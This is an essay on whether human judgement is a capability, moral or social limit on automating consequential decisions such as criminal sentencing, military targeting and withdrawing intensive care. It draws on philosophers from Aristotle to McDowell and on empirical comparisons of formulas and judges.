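# Human judgement in consequential decisions, and whether it limits automation

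## The question and three cases to test it on

People now use software in decisions they once made without it. Probation services use statistical scores to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, hospitals use programs that sort patients by urgency, and armed forces use systems that pick out possible targets from drone and radar feeds. Deciding how much to leave to these systems is partly an engineering question and partly a legal and philosophical one. Many people hold that some decisions, such as whom to kill, whom to imprison or when to stop treating a patient, call for human judgement, and that no machine should make them however good it becomes. Others reply that people often judge badly, and that someone facing prison or death deserves the best decision available, whether a person or a machine makes it.

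Judgement here means deciding a particular case when no rule fully determines the answer, and taking responsibility for the decision. It takes judgement to decide whether to report a colleague who has been stealing, but not to add up a bill. A consequential decision seriously affects someone's life, liberty, health or livelihood and is hard or impossible to undo.

Delegation means letting a machine's output settle a decision, whether or not a person formally signs it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Asking a system for background information need not be delegation, but adopting its answer with little checking and little thought about alternatives is. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had to draw such a line for the sentencing of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer. Judges may consider a score from COMPAS,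 a commercial program that predicts reoffending, but may not use it to determine how severe a sentence is, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). But in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) argues that in practice COMPAS has frequently become a stand-alone tool, which nobody intended.

The claim that judgement "limits automation" is ambiguous too. It may describe a capability limit (machines cannot make the decisions well), a moral limit (people should not hand the decisions to machines) or a social limit (people will not hand them over). One limit can easily exist without another. A legislature could, out of habit or fear, ban a machine that decides well, and an army could match a rival by fielding one that decides badly.

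### What "distinctively human" can mean

The strongest reading is that only humans can have judgement. Wood and Rebera (2026) come close to it in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They call practical judgement, virtue and intuition "distinctly human" and argue that these make possible insights that AI systems cannot reach. Showing this requires an argument about what machines are, because no list of their present failures could establish it.

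A more modest reading is that only humans have judgement now. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment*, the writer Kenan Malik (2020) borrows the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's contrast between judgement and "reckoning", or skilled calculation. Malik adds that a system with judgement must care about what it is thinking about, and writes, "Humans do. Machines don't." Smith ties judgement to a relationship with the world that humans have and machines do not, which sounds permanent. But Malik's sentence is in the present tense, and if it is read as describing the machines of 2020, it needs checking again whenever machines change.

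The remaining reading is that only humans may rightly exercise this judgement, whatever machines can do. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes a "Non-Delegable Core" of governing decisions that no government can legitimately delegate to algorithms "regardless of technical capability". These include decisions that use coercive power or have irreversible consequences. Neither benchmark results nor machine errors are evidence for or against this position, although writers who hold it often cite errors as illustrations.

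### The argument

Most versions of the case against delegation share a form. Some feature, call it F, makes judgement what it is, and then:

1. Consequential judgement requires F.
2. Machines lack F.
3. Nobody should delegate a consequential decision to something that would make it without F.

Writers have proposed several candidates for F: going beyond rules, caring about the outcome, acting for the right reasons, having the discretion to show mercy, being answerable for the decision, and respecting the person it concerns. The meaning of the first premise depends on which is chosen. If F is the ability to notice what a rule left out, the premise implies that decisions made without F will more often be wrong, which can be checked by counting errors. If F is respect, a decision made without it may be correct in every detail and still fall short of what the person deserved, and an error count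 would not show this.

The second premise often rests on a description of how machines work. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model's "judgment" as nothing more than a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, with no evaluation of truth, moral weight or consequences. The probability distribution is a fair account of how a model produces text, but it does not follow that no evaluation takes place. A description of token probabilities does not settle what the computation behind them represents, just as a description of neurons firing does not settle what a person is thinking about. Someone who asserts premise 2 has to say what F is and then show that machines lack it.

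The argument also assumes that the humans who would otherwise decide show F, a premise writers usually leave out. Without it, the argument gives no reason to prefer the person to the machine. If a clerk approves deportations at one a minute without reading the files, the clerk's decisions lack F too. Malik half concedes the point, granting that humans do not always act with judgement but insisting that all of them have the capacity for it. That is not enough for the argument, at least where F is care or attention, because the person whose file it is benefits only from the care or attention the clerk actually exercises. Malik could reply that the capacity explains why people hold the clerk to account and do not hold machines to account. But this changes F from attention to answerability, so the argument has to be made again for answerability.

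### A commander, a judge and a doctor

Suppose a commander is watching a drone feed at dusk. Software that merges the feed with radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports has marked a man beside a truck as a probable fighter. The sources disagree about the number of vehicles. The drone shows four, a patrol reported "a small convoy", and an intercepted request for fuel suggests a different number. Three people, one of them small enough to be a child, are moving around a house thirty metres away, and the truck may leave within minutes. The commander has to decide whether the man is a fighter and whether the likely harm to the people by the house would be excessive for the military gain. The law requires that second judgement but provides no formula for it. A lawful strike may still be wrong. Wood and Rebera point out that a system can correctly identify combatants whom soldiers may lawfully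 attack but miss the facts that bear on whether they should.

The defence company Anduril already sells merging software of this kind, a platform called Lattice that combines data from thousands of sensors into one picture, recommends actions and can assign tasks to weapons. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, finds no public evidence that Lattice has a language model at its core but expects such models to take over this work. In its strategy of January 2026, the US Department of Defense promises AI agents for every stage "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

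The judge, in a US federal court, is sentencing a bookkeeper with no earlier convictions who has pleaded guilty to fraud. About 97 per cent of convicted federal defendants plead guilty. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025) describes the procedure. A probation officer interviews the bookkeeper, investigates, and writes a report that proposes a calculation under the national sentencing guidelines. Both sides see the report at least 35 days before sentencing and may object. At the hearing, the judge rules on the disputes, listens to the lawyers, the bookkeeper and sometimes victims, and sets an offence level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from I to VI. Together, these determine which of the 258 boxes in the sentencing table applies. For level 20 and category I, the range is 33 to 41 months, as an excerpt in the legal guide *Federal Sentencing Guidelines*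 shows.

The guidelines have been advisory since 2005, so the judge must then consider a list of statutory factors and impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for the purposes of punishment. The judge might consider that the bookkeeper stole to pay for a parent's care, or that the employer went under and eleven people lost their jobs. In fiscal year 2024, judges imposed a sentence different from the one the guidelines led to in 20,255 of 61,678 cases, about 33 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026). These figures don't show whether judges improve on the guidelines when they depart from them. Congress created the guidelines because similar offenders were getting very different sentences from different judges.

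In the third case, a doctor in intensive care is treating a man of sixty-one whose heart stopped nine days ago. He is unconscious and on a ventilator. A prediction program estimates his chance of living independently again at four per cent. His wife says he would never have wanted this, while his son says he was a fighter and asks for two more weeks. He left nothing in writing about his wishes. The doctor can continue treatment, agree a date to reassess, or withdraw the ventilator and keep him comfortable while he dies. The estimate matters a good deal, but it does not settle whether a four per cent chance is enough, or for whom.

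Susienka separates judges and doctors from the users of autonomous weapons because judges and doctors rarely have to decide in seconds and have duties of care to the particular person in front of them. The commander has no such relationship with the man by the truck. An argument that holds for doctors may therefore fail for commanders, and the need for speed may excuse a use of machines in war that it would not excuse in court.

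### How machines reach a decision

A rule-based program follows instructions that people wrote in advance. The Sentencing Commission sent one, called ASSYST, to every federal probation office in June 1988. As its developers Simon, Gaes and Rhodes describe it in Federal Probation (1991), the officer enters the statutes of conviction and the program finds the matching guideline. It then looks up the points for the sum stolen, converts different drugs to a common measure (a gram of phenobarbital counts as 0.125 grams of marijuana), combines the counts and arrives at a box in the table. If the officer corrects a stolen sum from $12,000 to $112,000, every later figure changes with it. Anyone can trace the result back to a written rule. Where the guidelines are ambiguous or call for discretion, ASSYST only suggests possible solutions.

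A trained predictor gets its rule from past cases. Developers take records of people whose later history they know, choose factors such as age and criminal record, and use an algorithm to find the weights that best fit what happened. Ugwudike gives logistic regression as a typical method. In a toy version with invented weights, a person's score is z = −1.0 + 0.15 × (earlier convictions) − 0.03 × (years of age above 18), and the predicted chance of reoffending is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A man of 28 with six convictions scores −0.4, which gives 40 per cent. With twelve convictions he scores 0.5, which gives 62 per cent. The probation service in England and Wales uses a real predictor of this type, recently renamed the All Reoffending Predictor. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, class it as actuarial statistics rather than AI, and note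 that such tools need revalidating as patterns of offending change. Statewatch's *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* describes a version that gives the percentage likelihood of "any proven reoffending" within one and two years, so undetected crimes do not count. The predictor gives only a probability, so someone still has to decide what to do about a person at 40 per cent, or set a threshold for everyone in advance.

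A language-model agent is built on a neural network, a very large set of adjustable connection strengths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make such an agent. They first train the network on billions or trillions of examples, adjusting the connections when it makes mistakes, and then train it further by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Many such models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. To turn the model into an agent, developers add software that gives it a memory and tools such as search or control of a sensor. The agent then works in a loop: it drafts a plan, takes a step, reads the result and revises, until the output meets the goal or the agent stops to ask a question. Davidovic imagines a commander who types that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. The agent goes through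 the camera feeds, finds a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes in three of them, and returns a probable answer with reasons, though nobody wrote a rule telling it to look for blue cloth. Wood and Rebera call such systems opaque, meaning that nobody can reliably trace how the network gets from inputs such as these images to an answer.

### The accuracy test

The question for every argument against delegation is whether it would still hold if the machine were more accurate than the person. If it would not, the argument describes a capability limit and no longer applies once the machine improves enough. If it would, the argument rests on something other than error.

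Wood and Rebera offer an example that fails the test. An opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, a human reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. This is a good reason to keep the reviewer as long as the system makes mistakes that reviewers catch, but if the system made fewer mistakes than the reviewer, the worry would be that the reviewer might overrule it wrongly. Susienka's argument is meant to pass the test. Susienka argues that outsourcing a life sentence to AI threatens human dignity even if experts agree that the AI decided correctly, because the prisoner deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake.

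Simon Friis and James Riley put a similar test to the public in 2025. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises their survey of 2,357 US adults, who rated samples from a list of 940 occupations, first with AI as it was then and again imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30 to 58 per cent of occupations, but opposition did not change for some, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Most of the resistance therefore looked like doubt about AI's performance, and a small part looked like objection on principle. However, the second scenario changed cost as well as quality, so the rise does not measure the effect of accuracy alone. Respondents also rated whole jobs, and someone might accept an AI doctor for nearly everything but refuse one for decisions about a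 ventilator.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, was designed to isolate the principled objection to autonomous weapons. It drew on public debates over meaningful human control, the demand that people keep real control over what a weapon does. Respondents said whether they agreed with three statements, one of which was that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. None of the statements varies how well the weapon performs, so the answers don't show whether someone who agreed with all three would reconsider on learning that the machine would kill half as many civilians.

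The test also requires a question with a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether the man by the truck is a fighter, even if no one ever learns it, and there will eventually be one to whether the bookkeeper commits another fraud. But nothing that happens later will show that 36 months was correct and 24 was a mistake. The closest thing to accuracy in that choice is agreement with what well-informed people would decide after careful thought, and they disagree with each other.

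## Judgement compared with calculation and rule-following

The judge choosing between 24 and 36 months for the bookkeeper has a table, a range and a list of statutory factors, but these don't determine the sentence. Aristotle called the ability to choose well in such a case *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he distinguishes it from scientific knowledge, which concerns what holds everywhere, and from craft, which concerns making things. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) contrasts craft, which a teacher can pass on by instruction, with practical wisdom, which comes only through experience. As evidence, Aristotle noted that young people can be brilliant at geometry but are not considered wise, because wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years to gain.

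Aristotle also explained why good laws still need wise judges. A law has to be general, so it will eventually give the wrong result in some case. The judge should then decide as the legislator would have if he had considered that case. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

This account does not imply that only a human being could acquire practical wisdom. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) offers a possible reason for thinking that machines could not. Town planners' wisdom depends on working among offices, routines and colleagues, and they have to keep renewing it there, so a model trained on a fixed set of data may lack something that more computing power would not supply. But this is as much an objection to how models are currently trained and used as to machines themselves. A planning office could give a system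 a permanent role in its work and retrain it on the results of its advice.

### Kant's regress

Aristotle's argument depends on laws being incomplete, but Immanuel Kant's, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), would hold even if they were perfect. A rule applies to cases of a certain kind, so whoever uses it must recognise that the case in hand is of that kind. A second rule could describe how to recognise such cases, but someone would then have to recognise that the second rule applies, and a third rule would raise the same problem. For example, the law of war forbids a commander to attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A manual could define "excessive" and "civilian", but the commander would still have to decide whether a man standing beside a truck fits the definition of a civilian. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that can be practised but not taught.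 He remarked that a doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules and still stumble in applying them.

In 1790 Kant added a second kind of judgement, for cases where the person has no rule and must find a general idea that fits. The doctor whose patient left no written wishes and has a divided family is closer to that situation. But the regress arises even in the easier cases, where everyone agrees on the rule.

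*Judge AI* (2026), a case study of language models as judges, suggests that they may be suitable only where a court can apply the rules mechanically and a social consensus supports doing so. Someone has to decide which cases meet those conditions, and that takes judgement too. A court could let either side object to how its case was classified, which would catch some mistakes, but only if the parties noticed what was unusual about their case.

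If applying a rule always required consulting a further rule, the regress would never end, so at some point something has to apply a rule without looking up how. Kant attributed this to a faculty of the mind, but his argument doesn't establish what such a faculty must be made of.

### People who calculate, and what Weizenbaum objected to

In 1971 newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of American decision-making on Vietnam. The political theorist Hannah Arendt responded with an essay, "Lying in Politics", about planners who put percentages on the risks and returns of their options and prided themselves on being rational. She wrote that their memos gave the impression that a computer was loose in Southeast Asia, and that the "problems-solvers did not judge; they calculated." For Arendt, judging means considering a matter from other people's standpoints, and she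 thought human affairs were too unpredictable to follow anything like the laws of physics.

The Vietnam planners were clever people. If Arendt was right that they calculated where they ought to have judged, putting a person in charge does not guarantee judgement. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, see the same thing in the COVID-19 pandemic. Some governments kept questioning the data that went into their models and weighing the social costs of each measure. Others let the infection rate and hospital capacity determine what they did. The example illustrates the distinction well, but it does not show that the first group did better. Arendt's case, similarly, is weak evidence about what careful calculation would have achieved. She noted herself that the intelligence services had often reported accurately on Vietnam and that the planners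 had ignored them, which is poor calculation as well as poor judgement.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, took up Arendt's contrast in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which he subtitled "From Judgment to Calculation". Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple chatbot, and had been disturbed that users believed it was intelligent. John McCarthy, another computer scientist, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered that there is nothing. In reply, in a passage that *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes, Weizenbaum grants that "computers can make judicial decisions", and psychiatric judgements too. His main claim is that nobody ought to give them such tasks. They might get some of the decisions right, but only on "bases no human being should be willing to accept".

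This is a moral limit, and it passes the accuracy test because Weizenbaum objects even when he supposes that the decision is correct. He ends the passage with a weaker claim, that since nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" limits this claim, which would not apply to a wise computer.

Anyone who holds that machines should never make these decisions must explain what is wrong with the basis on which machines decide. Weizenbaum's explanation was that a computer has not lived a human life, so any intelligence it has must remain alien to human concerns. That was easier to accept of the programs of 1976 than of models trained on an enormous quantity of human writing. A defender can reply that reading about grief is not the same as grieving. That is true, but many judges have never lived anything like the lives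 of the people they sentence, and few people would call their sentences unacceptable for that reason alone. Weizenbaum may still be right that computers ought not to make such decisions, but his conclusion needs a further argument about what a decision-maker owes the person whose case it is, which the contrast between judgement and calculation does not provide.

### Smith's conditions

Brian Cantwell Smith, the philosopher from whom Malik took the term "reckoning", tried to specify what calculation leaves out. He applied the term to both generations of AI. The first used logic to draw long chains of inference from a few facts. The second, which includes today's neural networks, makes shallow inferences across a vast number of weakly related variables. Smith thought the second worked better because the world does not come divided into objects. People divide it up, or "register" it, according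 to their interests and projects, and a network that retains fine detail can sometimes learn to do this too. His argument therefore does not depend on machines being limited to rules that programmers wrote.

In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith lists what AI systems would need to have judgement. A system must be oriented towards the world itself, not just the representations it receives. It must distinguish appearance from reality and defer to reality. Something must be at stake for it, so that it cares about getting things right, though this condition has its own difficulties. And it must be ready to give up its way of registering the world when that no longer makes sense of things. Smith gives the example of a cup of coffee that seems to leap two inches into the air. He would not believe it, and would suspect that he had blinked or that someone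 had jostled the desk, because he knows that cups don't do that.

Some of this looks testable. Software that merges the commander's feeds could compare the drone's four vehicles with the patrol's "small convoy", treat the mismatch as a sign that one source is wrong, and ask for another pass. Smith could answer that the software would only be comparing one representation with another, but people also have only their senses, their memories and what colleagues tell them. If people differ from the software because they are committed to there being a world that the reports describe, no performance test will directly reveal that commitment, and Smith needs a reason to think that decisions are worse without it.

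Smith argues that no finite model contains everything relevant, so a system that only reckons will eventually fail on something its model left out. He compares such a system to a child who, after a catastrophe, protests, "But I did everything you said!" His argument predicts errors, so it describes a capability limit, and evidence can count against it. In his 2019 book, Smith wrote that no approach to AI then in use or on the horizon had begun to address what building judgement would involve. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026) that this is still so, because language models receive the world already registered, in the form of human text, and have no self for which anything is at stake.

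Smith feared that people would use reckoning systems in situations that require genuine judgement, but he gave no method for identifying those situations. If they are the situations that only a committed agent gets right, measuring performance will help to identify them. But if a decision can require judgement even when a reckoning system would get it right, Smith is relying on a moral claim like Weizenbaum's.

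### The uncodifiability argument

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better sensors and software could never remove. Their first attempt turns the limits of rules into an argument about machines. Set out in full, it runs:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a finite set of rules.
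2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.
4. Whoever decides to kill in war must be able to exercise moral judgement.
5. So nobody should leave that decision to a machine.

The fourth premise comes from just war theory, the tradition about when and how people may fight. Purves and colleagues adopt the view that those who fight must be able to recognise and respond to moral reasons. But most of the philosophical support goes to the second premise.

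The classic source is McDowell (1979), *Virtue and Reason*. McDowell denies that any adult moral outlook fits into general principles, so a kind person's ability to tell when a situation calls for kindness can't be explained as deducing what to do from a principle and an observed fact. However subtle the code, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". In his example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Several facts about the evening could have moved this person, but a good person sees one of them as the fact that matters, and no ranking drawn up in advance could settle which fact that will be in every situation.

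McDowell says it should be clear "to an unprejudiced eye" that codes must fail. He doesn't prove this, but attacks the prejudice, which is the idea that consistent thinking must rest on a formula. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008, sincerely believing that this is going on in the same way. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fitted both the rule we had in mind and the pupil's. Stating the rule again would not help, since the pupil would take the statement in the same odd way. McDowell argues that most of us apply the rule in the same way because we share a human nature and a way of life, including a sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on this, he sees no reason to distrust a moral judgement merely because it does too.

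Jonathan Dancy's particularism goes further, holding that a fact which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I learn that you stole it from the library. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have objected that a longer principle could include the exception, such as "return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it". Dancy can then produce another exception, and they can lengthen the principle again. Nobody has finished listing the exceptions, but it doesn't follow that the list is infinite.

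But the second premise does not depend on Dancy's view. Purves and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, who thought human affairs too complicated for rules without exceptions, and W. D. Ross, who believed in general duties but thought that deciding which is weightier in a given case takes judgement.

The other main support came from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick out a familiar face from a million without being able to say how. Economists later used the idea to explain which jobs resist automation. The example no longer works well as an argument about machines, because software now recognises faces although nobody has explained how people do it. Polanyi showed that experts cannot write down everything they know, but it takes a further assumption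 to conclude that knowledge cannot be acquired unless it is written down.

### Systems that learn from cases

That assumption, the first premise, is the weak point. Purves and colleagues say little in its defence, since programmers do build software out of instructions. They rely on Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued for decades that a list of instructions could not reproduce tacit skill. But a developer who trains a neural network on examples does not write down the principles it will use to sort cases.

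"Codify" can therefore mean writing principles that a person could read and apply, or specifying any finite procedure at all. A trained network is a finite procedure, since its connection strengths fit in a file and someone with enough time could do the arithmetic by hand. If codifying means specifying a finite procedure, the first premise is true, but McDowell and Dancy have given no reason to accept the second, because their evidence concerns codes that people write and apply. If it means writing usable principles, the second premise is plausible but the first is false. The argument needs a single sense of "codify" that makes both premises true, and its defenders have not found one.

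Some developers now start from much the same observation as McDowell. *Living constitutions* (2026) compares two versions of the document that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models. The 2023 version consisted of short, precise rules about which response to choose, drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current version gives reasons and aims at good judgement. In it, Anthropic writes that judgement can adapt to new situations in ways that fixed rules cannot, but is less predictable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls this approach more robust to change "in principle". The document is not evidence that training has achieved Anthropic's aims, but it does show that some developers no longer assume they must first codify what they want.

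In the same document, however, Anthropic also says it thinks clear rules make most sense when errors would be so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what the system does. Decisions about killing and imprisonment fit that description. Congress had a related worry about unpredictability when it created the sentencing guidelines. Someone can accept McDowell's account of kindness and still want a judge, human or not, to follow rules more closely than a friend would.

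Learning from cases also raises the problem of the pupil who wrote 1004. Any finite set of examples can be continued in many ways, and a network may pick one that no human would. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* reports that models trained on human feedback answered that one should not harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but that one may torture a woman for the same purpose. Dreyfus anticipated this problem in the 1992 edition of his book on the limits of computers. He accepted that neural networks avoid the difficulty about rules, but argued that a network would have to share our needs, emotions and something like our bodies before it generalised from examples as we do.

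This argument is different from the one about codifiability, and better. It predicts that machines will diverge from people in cases unlike those they learned from. *Judge AI* leaves open whether a model would match human judges in outlying cases that its training texts do not represent. The evidence so far is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Jin and colleagues, who tested models on cases in which people might think it acceptable to break a rule. Having the model reason step by step improved its predictions of what people would say. In dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, larger models came close to people's average preferences but showed almost no variation, while people's answers were more graded. Resembling people is also an imperfect goal, since people disagree and are sometimes wrong. The argument also fails if Dreyfus's prediction does,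 so it cannot be the permanent objection that Purves and colleagues were looking for.

Kant's regress does not show that a network cannot judge. One might object that a network consists entirely of rules, so it cannot contain what judgement requires, something that applies rules without consulting any. But a processor adds because of how its circuits are arranged, without consulting a rule for addition. Neurons likewise follow physical and chemical laws without looking them up. If the regress ruled out judgement in anything whose parts behave lawfully, it would rule it out in brains. If brains avoid the regress because they apply rules without consulting them, circuits can avoid it in the same way. One can still hold that brains do something no computer could, but that needs a separate argument.

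McDowell saw part of this. He grants in an aside that a physiological mechanism might explain why we can be confident that someone will not suddenly write 1004 instead of 1002, but he adds that this would not capture what we expect of the person. Someone could go on correctly with 1002 and 1004 while feeling that mere habit had taken over from reason, and something would still seem to have gone wrong. Perhaps it would have, but the problem would be how the person relates to the answers. Such an objection to machines would concern whether they act for reasons, and would no longer depend on whether anyone can write the rules down.

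### Whether calculation can replace judgement at all

Arendt, Weizenbaum and Smith all worried that calculation would replace judgement. The philosopher Daniel Stader thinks it cannot, because a calculation has no purpose or meaning until people give it one. One of his examples is a recipe that says "add a dash of salt". A cook learns by practice how much that is. Anyone who builds an automatic cake machine has to decide how much salt to release, when and where, and the machine repeats those decisions in every cake. Neural networks take more of their structure from data, but people still select the data, set the task and interpret the result.

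The reoffending predictor in England and Wales fits this description, since people chose what it counts as reoffending and people decide what follows from a score. Stader calls any use of such an output "prejudiced", in a sense he takes from Arendt and Hans-Georg Gadamer and does not mean as an insult. A prejudice here is something people take for granted, often an earlier judgement they carry forward without re-examining. He therefore wants institutions to disclose the human judgements built into a system, including its definitions and choice of data, and cares less about the technical details.

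This is a good answer to anyone who calls a risk score objective, but it does not show that each decision still involves judgement. The officials who defined reoffending never met the man with the 40 per cent score. If a court detained everyone above a threshold, people would have judged the policy without judging his case. So calculation can displace judgement about the particular case, which is the kind that matters to the person concerned, even if it always depends on judgement elsewhere.

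Stader also assumes a deep difference between human purposes and those that people build into machines. He agrees that people get many of their purposes from upbringing and tradition, so the difference cannot be just that a machine's purposes come from outside. He bases it instead on time. People judge with a past and an open future, and can question the framework they started with, while an algorithm repeats the same kind of process on different data. That description fits the reoffending predictor, but it is harder to apply to an agent that keeps a memory, reads the results of its actions and revises its plan. Stader would have to explain how those revisions differ from what people do when they judge.

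### Judgement as next-word prediction

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc make the broadest case that machines do not judge. They describe text generation as a walk across a network of words. They argue that nothing in the walk separates a true continuation from a false one, and that more data only makes the probability of each step more exact. They compare this process with human judgement in seven stages, from perception to the weighing of values, and find that the two diverge at every stage. For instance, people can notice that they do not know something and withhold judgement, but a model has to produce a next word, and they think it generates "I'm not sure" in the same way as any other text.

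Whether a model evaluates anything depends on how it computes its token probabilities, and the probabilities alone do not settle this. Suppose a patient's full record is followed by the words "his chance of recovery is". To predict what a careful doctor would write next, a model might have to do something close to estimating that chance. Whether a given model does this is an open question about its internal computation.

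Models also have some means of monitoring their own reliability. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models could estimate fairly well how likely their answers were to be right, though less well on unfamiliar tasks. This limited sensitivity to error falls well short of the commitment to truth that Smith required.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make a claim that does not depend on what happens inside a model. They use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, and they say it persists even when the answers are accurate. The failure is partly the reader's. If a doctor accepts a model's fluent recommendation to withdraw a ventilator without weighing the prognosis or what the patient's wife and son have said, the doctor has not judged the case, whether or not the model has.

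## How machine decisions compare with human ones

Brian Cantwell Smith predicted that a system that only calculates will eventually fail on something its model left out. People overlook things too, so in practice it matters whether people or machines fail more often. Psychologists began comparing the two in the 1950s, when the "machine" was usually a short sum that a clerk could do on paper.

### Formulas against clinicians

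In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about twenty studies in which trained professionals and a simple formula had predicted the same thing, such as whether a student would do well or a prisoner would break parole. The professionals could often draw on interviews and everything else they knew, while the formula only added up points for a handful of facts. In about half the comparisons the two were equally accurate, and in nearly all the rest the formula was more accurate.

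*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, compared clinicians' predictions with those of mechanical methods, such as statistical formulas, across 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent, with the rest roughly tied. Experienced clinicians fared no better against the mechanical methods than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews. However, the studies could only test predictions whose outcomes had been recorded, and predicting that a patient will relapse is only part of deciding what to do about it.

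Meehl gave the best-known example of an obvious objection to formulas, which is that they can miss exceptional facts. A formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now ignore the formula. Nobody could have listed every such accident in advance, and McDowell later made a similar argument about moral rules. Meehl accepted this, but he thought that such exceptions were rare and that clinicians kept seeing them where there were none. The clinicians in these studies were generally free to act on any exception they noticed, but on average they were still less accurate than the formulas.

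### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared machine predictions with New York City judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers had records of about 750,000 such decisions from 2008 to 2013, and they trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

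It is hard to check the model against the judges because the data show whether a defendant turned up for his hearing only if the judge released him. A judge may jail someone because of something visible in the courtroom that never entered the data, so a jailed defendant may be riskier than a released one with the same record. The data therefore can't show whether the model is wrong when it predicts that a jailed defendant would have turned up.

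The researchers used the differences between judges to avoid guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. The courts assigned cases more or less at random, so the two groups of 100 should be alike. The later behaviour of the lenient judge's 90 is on record. The researchers could therefore remove the ten whom the model rated riskiest, as if it had jailed them, and compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with the number among the strict judge's 80.

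Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. The estimated reductions come from a simulation, and real judges would not have followed the model every time.

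The law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran raise a different doubt in *Judge AI*. Many New York judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime, which the statute left out, and few legal disputes depend on a single measurable quantity. If those judges had a broader aim, scoring them on the narrow one treats their other concerns as mistakes. Kleinberg's team had partly anticipated this objection. In their simulations, the model also reduced violent crime, and could do so while jailing a smaller share of minority defendants, so it is hard to think of a respectable aim that the judges served better.

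The doctor's prognosis program has a worse version of the same problem. Many patients who stay unconscious after their heart has stopped die because doctors withdraw treatment, expecting no recovery. Each of those deaths enters the data as a bad outcome. An estimate of four per cent may therefore partly measure how soon earlier doctors withdrew treatment. Researchers can look at hospitals where doctors rarely do this, but those hospitals may differ in other ways.

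### Noise

One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between people's judgements of the same case. It differs from bias, which pushes everyone's judgements in the same direction.

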